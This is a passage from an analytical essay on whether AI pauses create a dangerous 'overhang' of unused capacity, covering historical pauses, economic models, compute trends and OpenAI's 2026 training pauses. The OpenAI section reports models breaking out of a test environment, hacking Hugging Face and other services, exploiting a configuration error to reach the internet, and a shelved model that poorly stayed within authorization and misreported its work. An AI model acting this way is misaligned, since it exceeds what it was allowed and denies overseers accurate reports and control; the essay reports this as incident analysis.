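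"Several hundred graphs" also makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. The claim can only be tested on technologies whose development paused for an outside reason and later resumed without that obstacle, and Heninger does not say how many there were. If there were only five, finding no full recovery would still be compatible with a true recovery rate of 45%. His suitably modest conclusion was that an overhang was plausible and would be bad, but that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all.

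### Warships after the naval treaties

One reader of the study proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 almost stopped battleship construction until its limits lapsed in 1936, while aircraft and the techniques for flying them from ships kept improving. The reader counted a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one and calculated that the American fleet grew during the Second World War from the equivalent of 7.3 full-sized carriers to 61.2 by 1945, or about 8.4 times.

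Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for any other great power. A naval-history blogger then persuaded him not to trust the figures, which mix warships with auxiliary ships and seem to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. Heninger also doubted that tonnage is a good measure of technology, since it mostly reflects the share of its income that a country chooses to spend on its navy.

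Another commenter pointed out that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, and would not have had more than 30 large carriers in 1945 without the treaties and the war. To isolate the effect of the treaties, we have to compare the real world with one that had the war but never had the treaties. In that world the navy would have entered the war with more ships and then built as fast as it could, so by 1945 it would probably have been at least as large as the real one. The factor of 8.4 therefore mostly reflects the war. The effect of an AI pause could be hard to isolate for the same reason. The reader expected that a pause would probably end with a war, and governments at war would spend more on AI whether or not they had paused before.

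The reader also objected to the standard of proof, arguing that an overhang doesn't require full catch-up. If the world paused from 2030 to 2035, AI in 2040 would be less advanced than without the pause, but 2035 could still bring a more sudden change than any year would have brought otherwise. A participant in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly expected that progress might gradually make up part of the delay. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but the critical period just before it would be shorter.

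Heninger searched for complete returns to a trend, so he could have missed partial catch-up. This weakens his "No" but doesn't overturn it, because he also reports that growth after many pauses was similar or slower, so those cases show no catch-up.

### Does a pause slow chips as well?

Demand for chips is central to *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024), a forum post that its author wrote in August 2023 and published later. It complains that people who bring up overhangs often leave unclear which of four things they are arguing:

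- A pause would do more harm than good.
- A pause would help less than it seems to.
- Campaigning for a pause would bring bad publicity.
- The effort of campaigning would achieve more elsewhere.

The post focuses on whether a pause would do more harm than good. According to the author, people who think it would must believe two things. The first is that researchers will learn most about making AI safe from models that are close to superhuman. The second is that after a pause, AI will pass through this stage so quickly that researchers will know less, at the same level of capability, than they would have without a pause. The author sets the first belief aside and argues against the second.

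In a simple example, AI becomes dangerous at 10 points of capability. Without a pause, it gains one point per period, so researchers get a full period with a model at 7 points and another with a model at 8. If labs instead stay at 0 for nine periods and gain all 10 points in the tenth, researchers get almost no time with either. The author's main objection was that labs would not gain all 10 points in the last period, because a pause reduces demand for nearly everything progress requires. Chipmakers would invest less in research and production, labs would spend less on experiments and software, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of this work has to happen in a fixed order, so much of the missing progress could take nearly as long after the pause as it would have without one.

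If the final approach to superhuman AI would normally take two years but takes only 18 months after a pause, researchers lose six months with advanced models, though they have had the whole pause to work on safety. They lose a lot only if labs use up the overhang within months, which the author considered unlikely. If superhuman AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended, the pause gives researchers more time overall.

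The author cited the chip shortage of 2023 as evidence. If manufacturers expanded too cautiously during a boom, they would presumably be even more cautious after losing some of their largest customers. A critic drew the opposite conclusion, since three years of production would make far more chips available when the pause ended. The shortage suggests that chips were limiting progress at the time, but it happened without a pause, so it can't show how manufacturers would respond to one.

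Other objections were that Nvidia had built its business on video games, and that demand for running existing models would keep growing. The second objection is stronger now, because inference takes a large share of OpenAI's compute and a ban on large training runs would not affect inference. One commenter doubted that a pause of less than about five years would discourage anyone from entering the field.

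### From 64x to 32,000x

The same critic calculated how large a jump a three-year pause could cause. Nvidia would release three generations of graphics card, each four times as good as the last, as the RTX 4090 was compared with the 3090, so a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute. Algorithms had improved faster than hardware in the past, so they would contribute at least another 64x. Each year, companies would also double what they were willing to spend on a single run, which gives 8x. Multiplied together, these factors make 32,768x.

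The hardware factor is far too high, because it requires compute per dollar to grow fourfold every year. At 1.35 times a year, compute per dollar would grow only 2.5-fold in three years. The critic compared Nvidia's 3090 and 4090, but Nvidia released them about two years apart, not one, and the comparison was for running models, not training them.

The factor for algorithms is more reasonable. A gain of 64x in three years is 4x a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5x a year, or 43x over three years. But their model ties this gain to the growth of compute for experiments. If a pause halved that growth, the annual gain would eventually fall to about 1.9x, or 6.5x over three years. So the 64x figure assumes that research continues at full speed. It might if governments capped only the largest training runs, since labs could use the freed chips for experiments.

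A doubling of spending each year looks cautious, since the *International AI Safety Report*'s rates imply that spending on the largest runs grew about threefold a year. But companies paid for each larger model in the hope of selling it or impressing investors, and during a pause they would have no larger model to sell. The post questioned whether labs would become willing to spend more and more throughout a pause of, say, ten years.

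Hardware and spending together imply a run with 512 times as much raw compute. That is roughly three times the increase over Grok 4 that all the world's chips could produce in three months.

With these corrections, the result depends mostly on what the pause covers:

| Three-year factor | The critic | Cap on the largest runs | Halt to all AI research and investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 64 | 2.5 | 2.5 at most |
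| Algorithms | 64 | 43 | 1 |
| Spending on one run | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Possible jump | 32,768x | about 850x | 2.5x at most |
| Gap at the end of the pause | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

Without a pause, fourfold annual growth in training compute and 3.5-fold annual improvement in algorithms would have raised effective compute about 2,700-fold over the same three years. Labs could therefore jump 850-fold after a cap and still be behind where they would have been without it. The critic's figure would put them 12 times ahead of that level, and it's hard to see how a pause could do that. But an 850-fold jump is enormous, so the critic's worry about a sudden change still applies to this kind of pause.

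The critic expected a pause to cap the largest runs, while the author described a fall in every input to progress. A later commenter called this difference the crux. The commenter thought the author would be right if governments stopped AI research thoroughly, but that a cap, the only pause anyone can realistically hope for, would leave "90% of the problem". On the figures in the table, a complete halt does better on both measures, since it prevents more progress than a cap and leaves less room for a jump.

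A cap could also bring more developers into the later race. The commenter expected new companies to use the time to learn what the leading labs know. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, a moratorium could let compute accumulate or leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race when it ends. Another participant wanted to target factories for the most advanced chips instead, because nobody can make up a five-year delay to a factory the way developers can catch up in software.

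### When compute keeps growing

Two economic models from 2026 assume that compute keeps growing at the same rate during a pause, which the 2024 post disputes. Gan models one lab during an 18-month takeoff in which compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does. The lab faces state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the monthly risk from operating a model of a given capability, so it builds up over time. Step hazard is the risk from advancing to a more capable model, and it depends on how far the lab advances but not on how fast. At full speed, the two contribute equally to a 75% probability of catastrophe, a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project.

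Suppose the lab stops for a year at the start, learns nothing about safety, and then resumes with four times the compute. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the lab resumes at twice its earlier speed. It then finishes in about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months.

This is the partial catch-up that people fear, yet in the model it reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. The change in cumulative hazard is

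$$\Delta H = \delta\,h(F_*) - \int_{F_*}^{1} h(F)\,\bigl[t_0'(F) - t_p'(F)\bigr]\,dF$$

where $\delta$ is the length of the pause in months, $F_*$ is the capability at which the lab pauses, and $h(F)$ is the state hazard at capability $F$. The terms $t_0'$ and $t_p'$ are the time the lab spends per unit of capability without and with the pause. Waiting adds 0.028 to the hazard, because the first model isn't very dangerous. Passing through the later, more dangerous levels faster saves 0.201. The saving changes little with the date of the pause, but waiting becomes costlier as the paused model becomes more dangerous. If the lab learns nothing, a year-long pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

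The result depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. Gan follows a 2026 paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner in distinguishing risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress, and in warning that faster catch-up could add risk if danger rises more steeply than speed. If step hazard grew with the square of speed instead, and full-speed development were as risky as before, the same pause would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%. People who worry about overhangs presumably believe something like this, since researchers with less time to study each model may miss more of its faults.

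What the lab does during the pause matters much more in this model than the catch-up afterwards. If it moves its research compute to safety work for a year, starting six weeks into the takeoff, and then resumes at its usual research share, the probability of catastrophe falls to 20%. Gan adapts the test for whether another month of delay is worthwhile from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) and an earlier model by Damon Binder. Another month is worthwhile if the safety knowledge gained, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard of waiting.

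Bostrom is also the source of the idea that a later pause can be worth more because stronger models make safety research more productive. His models consider only the interests of people alive today, and for many settings he recommends reaching AGI quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment. In Gan's scenario, the best time to start a year-long pause is immediately if safety research stays equally productive throughout, and about nine months in if that productivity triples during takeoff and half of early knowledge becomes obsolete.

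Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and Gan notes that Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. A brief pause leaves less time for compute to accumulate. At the growth rate Gan uses, compute grows by about 26% in two months and quadruples in a year.

Regulators also don't have to let a lab use the whole overhang. After a year's pause, the lab in Gan's model could follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If regulators held it to that share, takeoff would last the usual 18 months and there would be no catch-up. Heninger's definition doesn't cover this case because it assumes the pause ends completely.

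*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a danger that arises before a pause ends. Two rival countries agree to pause AI development, and the one that is six months behind considers continuing in secret. At the start, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. After two years of growing compute, it would need fewer than six, which leaves the leader less time to discover the breach and respond. Deterring a breach therefore takes more monitoring as the pause goes on, and after almost 19 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which is longer than the agreement lasts in any of these cases.

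Gan's numbers are illustrative, and both models hold the growth of compute fixed. If a pause reduced investment in chips, as Heninger and the 2024 post expect, labs would catch up less afterwards and the agreement would last longer.

### Companies' own promises to pause

Some AI companies have adopted responsible scaling policies. One common form is a conditional pause, in which a company promises to stop scaling up its models if it observes a specified danger and to resume once it has specified protections in place. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during such a pause, just as they would during a government-imposed one. In forum discussions, critics have asked why people raise overhangs as an objection to government pauses but hardly ever to these policies. One argued that the concern applies to both or to neither, and hoped somebody would at least write that the policies cause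 an overhang but are worth it.

Supporters of responsible scaling policies described them as a way of pausing. *RSPs are pauses done right* presents them as the concrete proposal that campaigns for a pause lack. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* favours them partly because they make a pause more likely if a company can't introduce protections quickly enough. Someone can also reject a pause and still favour the policies. *We're not ready* welcomes them as a compromise, but its passage on algorithmic progress guesses that one kind of pause is "a bad thing".

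Defenders of these policies usually argue that pauses would be shorter because companies would develop protections as they went along, and a shorter pause would create only a small overhang. At the growth rates used for the invented lab, a three-month pause leaves it behind where it would have been by a factor of 1.5, compared with 25 after two years. But a conditional promise doesn't limit the length of a pause, which lasts until the protections work. One participant suspected that companies did not plan to pause in any way that would hurt their business. A policy that never leads to a pause causes no overhang, but it also doesn't provide the protection a pause would.

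Another participant gave a better defence. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe today can reject an immediate pause because the overhang would add risk, and still want a company to pause after it discovers a greater danger. These views are consistent as long as the person also counts the overhang as a drawback of the later pause.

When only one company pauses, as OpenAI did in 2026, its competitors carry on, so the pause mostly sets back that company, and the most advanced AI in the world may be as advanced as it would have been without the pause. If all the leading companies adopted similar policies and reached their thresholds at about the same time, the effect would be close to a cap on the largest training runs. Chips, algorithms and revenue from existing models could all keep growing, which by the figures above would allow a much larger jump than a complete halt of the same length.

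## GPT-3 in 2020 and OpenAI's pauses in 2026, measured against each baseline

In 2020 the largest technology companies could have paid for much bigger training runs but didn't, although nobody had asked them to hold back. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its training even though it was racing its rivals. The main facts of both cases are public, which makes the cases useful for comparing the baselines.

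### GPT-3 in the summer of 2020

GPT-3 took 3.14e23 FLOP to train. Jones compared this with what big companies could afford and put the gap at 2 to 3 orders of magnitude.

The figures in *Are we in an AI overhang?* also imply a gap between GPT-3 and what was technically feasible. GPT-3's 500 chips were about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. A buyer who ran a whole quarter's output, or 50,000 chips, for a year could have trained a model with 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, if engineers had been able to make that many chips work together.

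A government could in principle have spent more. Jones noted that the Apollo programme took a share of US output that would be worth about $1tn today, which by his rough estimate would pay for a training run a million times larger than GPT-3's. Nobody could have bought that many chips in 2020, so this gap of 6.0 orders of magnitude only makes sense if the government has years to close it.

GPT-3 was either far below the compute trend or slightly above it, depending on where the trend line starts. Jones wrote that the compute in the largest runs had been doubling every 3.5 months, mostly because investors were spending more. One possible starting point is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in October 2017, which by OpenAI's estimate took about half as much compute as GPT-3. After 31 months of doubling every 3.5 months, the largest run should have used about 230 times as much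 compute as GPT-3, so GPT-3 was 2.4 orders of magnitude below the line. If the line instead starts at T5, a Google language model from October 2019 that took about a tenth of GPT-3's compute, GPT-3 was 0.4 orders of magnitude above it.

| Baseline in mid-2020 | Reference level, relative to GPT-3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible: a quarter's output of Nvidia's data-centre chips, run for a year | 100x | 2.0 |
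| Feasible: a government spends $1tn over some years | 1,000,000x | 6.0 |
| Rational investor, if Jones was right about the returns | 100x to 1,000x | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Rational investor, on the beliefs of labs that doubted scaling | 1x or less | 0 or less |
| Trend: 3.5-month doubling since AlphaGo Zero | 230x | 2.4 |
| Trend: 3.5-month doubling since T5 | 0.4x | −0.4 |
| World without a pause | 1x | 0 |

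The people who argued about Jones's post accepted his figures for GPT-3's compute, its rough cost and the companies' budgets. The two investor rows differ because people disagreed about whether larger models would earn back their cost. The two trend rows use the same growth rate and differ only in which model the line starts from.

Google's own lab had already paid for a training run half the size of GPT-3's when it trained AlphaGo Zero to play a board game. This fits Gwern's view that the labs lacked the conviction, rather than the money, to train something like GPT-3 first.

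### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

After GPT-3, Gwern wrote that he would watch whether organisations beyond "the usual suspects", a list that included Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Facebook's AI lab, began to build very large models. The largest publicly described training run in the next 18 months was probably Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021. It had 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 270 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which gives 8.6e23 FLOP, or 2.7 times GPT-3's compute.

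Parameter counts grew much faster. One reader of Jones's post would not have been surprised if Google had released a trillion-parameter model before the end of 2020. Google published one in January 2021, days after the year ended. The Switch Transformer had up to 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3. But it used only a small part of its network for each token, and training it took less compute than training GPT-3. It could therefore count as the sudden jump that Jones feared if size is measured in parameters, but not if it is measured in compute.

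Google's PaLM followed in April 2022 with about 8 times GPT-3's training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 34 months after GPT-3. It has never published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates are around 2e25 FLOP, or about 64 times GPT-3's.

| Largest known run | Months after GPT-3 | Actual growth | Predicted by 3.5-month doubling | Predicted by 4x to 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
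| Megatron-Turing NLG | 18 | 2.7x | 35x | 8x to 11x |
| PaLM | 22 | 8x | 78x | 13x to 19x |
| GPT-4, when its training ended | 27 | 64x | 210x | 23x to 37x |
| GPT-4, at its release | 34 | 64x | 840x | 51x to 95x |

When GPT-4 was released in March 2023, it was 1.1 orders of magnitude short of the fast trend but in line with the slow one. A forecaster would therefore have reported a large overhang using the fast trend and none using the slow trend.

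People in 2020 knew about the fast trend but not the slow one, which was estimated from later data. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, summarises Epoch AI's estimates as 4.4x a year from 2010 to 2024 and 5x a year for the most advanced models since 2020. At 4.4x a year, training compute grows 66-fold in 34 months, which almost exactly matches the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The match is less impressive because both periods include GPT-4, so the estimates were partly based on it.

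The measured gap also depends on the date assigned to a model. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent the next seven months testing and adjusting it. If GPT-4 is dated to the end of its training, it was 0.2 to 0.5 orders of magnitude ahead of the slow trend. During those seven months, the largest publicly known training run was much smaller than the largest in existence, so an outsider would have seen a gap that OpenAI knew had already closed.

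Budgets throughout the period allowed larger runs. At GPT-3's price per unit of compute, a run with 64 times its compute would have cost about $320m, or 0.3% of the yearly budgets Jones had added up. It would also have needed about 64% of the data-centre chips Nvidia made in a quarter, running for a year. A rich company could therefore probably have paid for a run of GPT-4's size in 2020, though the resulting model would have been worse than GPT-4 because methods were less efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the same compute was about 12 times as effective in August 2022 as in May 2020.

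The verdict on Jones's forecast also depends on whether efficiency gains count. He was forecasting the compute that companies would buy, and by that measure even GPT-4, at 64 times GPT-3's compute, fell short of the hundredfold projects he expected within months. Multiplying 64 by a 12-fold efficiency gain gives about 750 times GPT-3's effective compute in 27 months, which is within the range of 100 to 1,000 times that he thought budgets could support. On that measure, a defender could say the scale-up arrived about two years late.

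The overhang in budgets did not close suddenly. By AI Impacts' method, GPT-4's lead over PaLM was worth about 18 months of progress at fourfold growth a year. GPT-4 came 11 months after PaLM, so it was roughly seven months early, or about 14 months early if counted from the end of its training. A hundredfold jump within six months of GPT-3 would have come almost three years early. On the slow trend, a gap of about half an order of magnitude opened by late 2021 and closed in 2022, but it was far smaller than the 2 to 3 orders of magnitude in Jones's claim.

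### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI then paused some aspects of training but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that right after the incident the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked the remaining workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many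 training and evaluation jobs for Astra, its next model, which it suspected of having critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. GPT-6 Astra came out that month.

Later in September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again, this time across more of its work. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them break out and reach the internet,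 and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed.

OpenAI also held back a finished update, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, nearly two months later.

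Anthropic, by contrast, said in August that it would not have to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Two weeks on Epoch's index

At about 15 points a year, two weeks of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index are worth

$$15 \times \frac{14}{365} \approx 0.6 \text{ points.}$$

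At the ordinary rate of progress, the 11-day pause in September amounts to a loss of 0.5 points. If the hold on the largest run began in late July, it probably lasted about five weeks, or 1.4 points. All these figures assume that progress stops completely during a pause, but much of OpenAI's work continued, so the true losses were probably smaller.

The index can't measure a change of 0.6 points reliably. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 model a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Scores also change between editions. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points, while Epoch AI's page on the model had given it 167. Rounding may account for part of that difference, but a full point would equal more than three weeks of progress.

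Such revisions are normal for this kind of index, because Epoch AI estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so a new result can change an old model's score. The statistical method was developed to compare students who took different exams. The two points that fix the scale may also change. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows two models to be compared directly. A direct comparison can be more precise than two separate scores suggest, because models tested on the same benchmarks share some of the error. Even so, an effect as small as that of a two-week pause would be hard to detect.

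Progress at the frontier also shows no overhang relative to the trend. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 by definition. Astra scored 166 or 167 about 13 months later, a rise of 15 or 16 points a year. Epoch AI had estimated 14 or 15 points a year from data that ended before Astra's release, which would have put the best model at 165 or 166. So Astra was on the trend or slightly above it, even though OpenAI had paused some of its training weeks before. Astra could not have influenced this estimate, unlike GPT-4, which could have influenced the compute trend it fits.

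Even if progress stayed on trend, the pause may have slowed it. Without the pause, Astra might have come out earlier, and progress would then have been slightly faster than the trend. OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

The effect of that delay depends on whether one looks at average progress or at the best model on a given day. At the average rate of progress over a year, a two-week delay amounts to 0.6 points. But best scores rise in steps, when a company releases a new model. Before Astra, OpenAI's best public model was probably GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 162. If the pause delayed Astra by two weeks, OpenAI's customers spent those two weeks with a model 4 points worse than they would otherwise have had. The world's best score was less affected, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164.

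### An unreleased model and the room to catch up

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest candidate for an overhang measured against feasibility. OpenAI had the model and chose not to release it, so its customers had a less advanced model than the company could have given them. Only OpenAI knows how large this gap was. But if "feasible" covers only models that met OpenAI's own standard for staying within their instructions, GPT-6.1 Astra was not a feasible release and there was no gap.

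Even a released model can leave a gap between what it can do and what its users can get it to do. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company tested a version with fewer restrictions, which it planned to offer for security work. The ordinary version refuses many requests that the model could carry out. OpenAI created this gap by deliberately limiting use, and it would exist even if the company had never paused.

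If the baseline is a rational investor, whether OpenAI had an overhang depends on how much another incident would have cost. OpenAI had strong reasons to release quickly, because Anthropic was competing for the same business customers and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25tn. But it had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Another incident could have cost OpenAI more than it would have earned from selling a slightly better model for two months. If OpenAI weighed these costs and acted on the result, it had no overhang by its own beliefs. It is unknown whether releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would in fact have earned more.

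The pauses also left little room for a jump when they ended. In two weeks, compute per dollar improves by about 1%, and OpenAI's total compute would grow by only about 5% even if it quadrupled every year. The new safeguards had a larger effect in the opposite direction. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. A fixed number of chips can then do only about 83% as much monitored work as before. Making up for this would take about seven weeks of growth at the fourfold rate, and the two pauses lasted 25 days combined.

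| Baseline in 2026 | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible, by any standard | GPT-6.1 Astra with the model customers had | Above zero, size unknown |
| Feasible, by OpenAI's safety standard | The best model it was willing to release with the one it had released | 0 |
| Rational investor, on OpenAI's beliefs | Its chosen release date with the actual one | 0 |
| Trend since GPT-5 | A predicted 165 or 166 points with Astra's 166 or 167 | −2 to 0 points |
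| World without the two-week pause | Average progress | up to 0.6 points |
| World without the two-week pause | OpenAI's best public model while Astra was late | 4 points, for up to two weeks |
| End of the two-week pause | Compute at fourfold yearly growth, before monitoring | 0.02 orders of magnitude |

The dates of the pauses, the work they covered, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and, to within about a point, Astra's score are not in dispute. Someone who calls the shelved model an overhang is comparing OpenAI's products with what it could have sold, while someone who points to the steady rise of Epoch's index is comparing the world's best model with past progress, so both can accept all these facts. Two factual questions remain open: how capable GPT-6.1 Astra was, and when Astra would have come out without the first pause.

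Events since October offer a rough test for catch-up growth. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. On the trend of 15 points a year, the best score would rise by 3 points in that time, to about 169 in mid-November. A much higher score would suggest faster progress after the September pause. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models lead the index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2, Anthropic's latest model, overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index that same month.

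A high score for GPT-6.2 Astra alone would not show that the pause caused a jump, because all the leading companies may have sped up for some other reason. A much larger gain for OpenAI than for Anthropic and Google since September would be better evidence. Even then, some of the gain could come from GPT-6.1 Astra, whose improvements OpenAI presumably carried over into the next version. Customers would then see two updates' worth of progress in one release, even though OpenAI's research had moved no faster than usual.

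## Whether unused capacity is a latent danger

People who warn of an overhang usually mean that the gap is dangerous as well as large, and the word lets them skip the steps in between. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers or users could do more with AI than they do.
2. Some event will lead them to use this capacity.
3. They will take it up faster than other people can adapt.
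4. That speed will make AI more dangerous than gradual use of the same capacity would have.

A baseline supports only premise 1. The engineer's count of all the world's chips gave the invented lab a gap of 3.0 orders of magnitude, but it doesn't show whether anyone will ever pool those chips, how long that would take, or what would go wrong if they did. A larger gap doesn't support the other premises either. The lab is 26 orders of magnitude below the physical limit set by the best possible software and chips running on sunlight, yet no foreseeable event would close that gap.

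The other premises need evidence of their own:

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A named event that is likely to happen, such as the end of a cap on training runs | Similar gaps that stayed open for years |
| Speed | An estimate of how long the gap takes to close, next to one of how long people need to prepare | Shortages of chips, power or engineers |
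| Added danger | A comparison of a fast and a gradual path to the same capability | Signs that most of the risk comes from time spent at each level |

In 2020 Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger larger projects within months. Larger projects followed, but the first one near the scale he expected, GPT-4, took more than two years. Premise 3 also depends on how long anyone needs to adapt, which Jones didn't estimate. A company that can retrain its staff in six months could adapt within two years, but a parliament that takes four years to pass a law could not.

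Premise 4 needs support, even though it can look obvious. In Gan's model, a year-long pause followed by faster progress lowers the probability of catastrophe under one assumption about how risk depends on speed and raises it under another.

It also matters how capable AI must be before it is dangerous. In the earlier example from *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, AI gains ten points of capability either steadily or all at once, and the jump looks worse because AI becomes dangerous only at 10 points. If AI became dangerous at 2 points, the steady path would expose the world to dangerous AI for eight of the ten periods, and the sudden path would do so for less than one period.

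Suppose someone is certain of premise 1 and gives each of the others a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The conclusion then has a 34% chance of being true. That may be enough to act on, but a person who says only "there is an overhang" sounds much surer.

### Overhangs everywhere

Critics of the word say that it turns any slack into a threat. Their best exhibit is a comment on *Are we in an AI overhang?* that added three overhangs to the one Jones had described:

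- An architecture overhang. Chip designers had found ways to do many calculations in parallel that lacked a good use until large neural networks came along. Makers of specialised AI chips were claiming gains of 100 to 1,000 times over ten years.
- A temporal resolution overhang. The largest models had about 10,000 times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, but computers work much faster than neurons. A brain-sized model might therefore learn in a tiny fraction of the time a person needs.
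- An inference overhang. Anybody who finishes training a useful model already has the hardware for many copies.

The commenter hoped this was paranoia, but added, "I am seeing overhangs everywhere!" Another reader suspected that the world had been in an overhang since ordinary people could first afford personal computers, because even a weak computer should be able to run an AGI capable of improving itself. By that standard, the overhang had lasted about 40 years. A warning that applied equally well throughout that time gives no one a reason to act in any particular year.

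People who accept the same facts can also disagree about whether an overhang is dangerous. Gwern called the difference in cost between training and running a model the "neural net overhang" and found it terrifying. Another reader found it reassuring, since an AI that is so expensive to train can't suddenly improve itself by retraining. Gwern replied that an AI wouldn't need to retrain, because GPT-3 can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, and developers can often compress a finished model to a small fraction of its size. Neither disputed the costs, but they disagreed about premise 3, which Gwern defended by explaining how the rapid change would happen.

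Under the same analysis, some of the three overhangs in the comment are more plausible dangers than others. A 1,000-fold gain over ten years is about a doubling every year, which is fast growth but not a jump. The temporal resolution overhang can't take effect until somebody builds a brain-sized model. The inference overhang is much more serious because it takes effect when training ends, and copying a model takes very little time. The critics are right to object to calling everything an overhang, but they haven't shown that all three are harmless.

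### Could anyone find that there is no overhang?

Whether unused capacity is a latent danger depends on the baseline. If the baseline includes any possible method, the gap stays open until engineers reach the limits of physics. If it includes only known methods on one lab's chips, the lab can close the gap by training on all of them. A trend line is even easier to test against, because progress can run ahead of it. An investor's own beliefs have the opposite problem from the first baseline, because the gap is nearly always zero.

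However, a speaker who doesn't say which quantity the overhang is in can hardly be wrong, because a lab will have a gap in either training or copies whatever it does with its chips. Chips that are training can't run copies of a model at the same time. When the invented lab trains on all its chips, it has a gap of 3.1 orders of magnitude in copies. If it ran copies on all of them instead, it would have a gap in training.

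The same happens when someone checks many quantities against their trends. If eight quantities vary independently and each is equally likely to be above or below its trend, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one will be below.

A defender can accept all of this and still argue that some unused capacity is dangerous, just as a fire inspector worries about petrol next to the boiler even though every house contains things that burn. But then the useful evidence is about what triggers the use of that capacity and how fast AI progresses afterwards. If governments lifted a cap on training runs and AI progressed no faster over the next two years than it had before the cap, the warning about a jump would have been wrong even though the unused capacity was real.

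### A "flimsy" bridge

In a 2023 forum discussion of OpenAI's strategy, one participant objected that the link between an overhang and a bad outcome "seems flimsy". The participant said that people who make this argument usually imagine another developer scaling up recklessly at the end, then use that developer as an excuse to scale up just as recklessly now. The participant would have found the argument more sincere if AI companies had also been scaling up something other than capabilities, such as a safety result with the kind of staff support that OpenAI gives a main training run.

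A speaker's motives don't determine whether the argument is right, and another participant called OpenAI's logic "obviously self-serving, but actually pretty solid". It is harder to answer the complaint that people assert premise 1 and then describe the disaster without explaining how one leads to the other.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that in such cases we should assume the direct effect outweighs the side effects until somebody has looked at the details, though sometimes it doesn't. The direct effect of a pause is to delay dangerous AI, and any overhang is a side effect of the delay. A later commenter agreed, and added that whoever brings up the overhang has to show that it matters for the proposal under discussion. On this view, the overhang is a reason to double-check a proposal's numbers, but seldom a reason to reject it. The commenter also conceded that supporters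 of a pause often have no concrete proposal to check, which lets an opponent with a few figures look more rigorous than they are.

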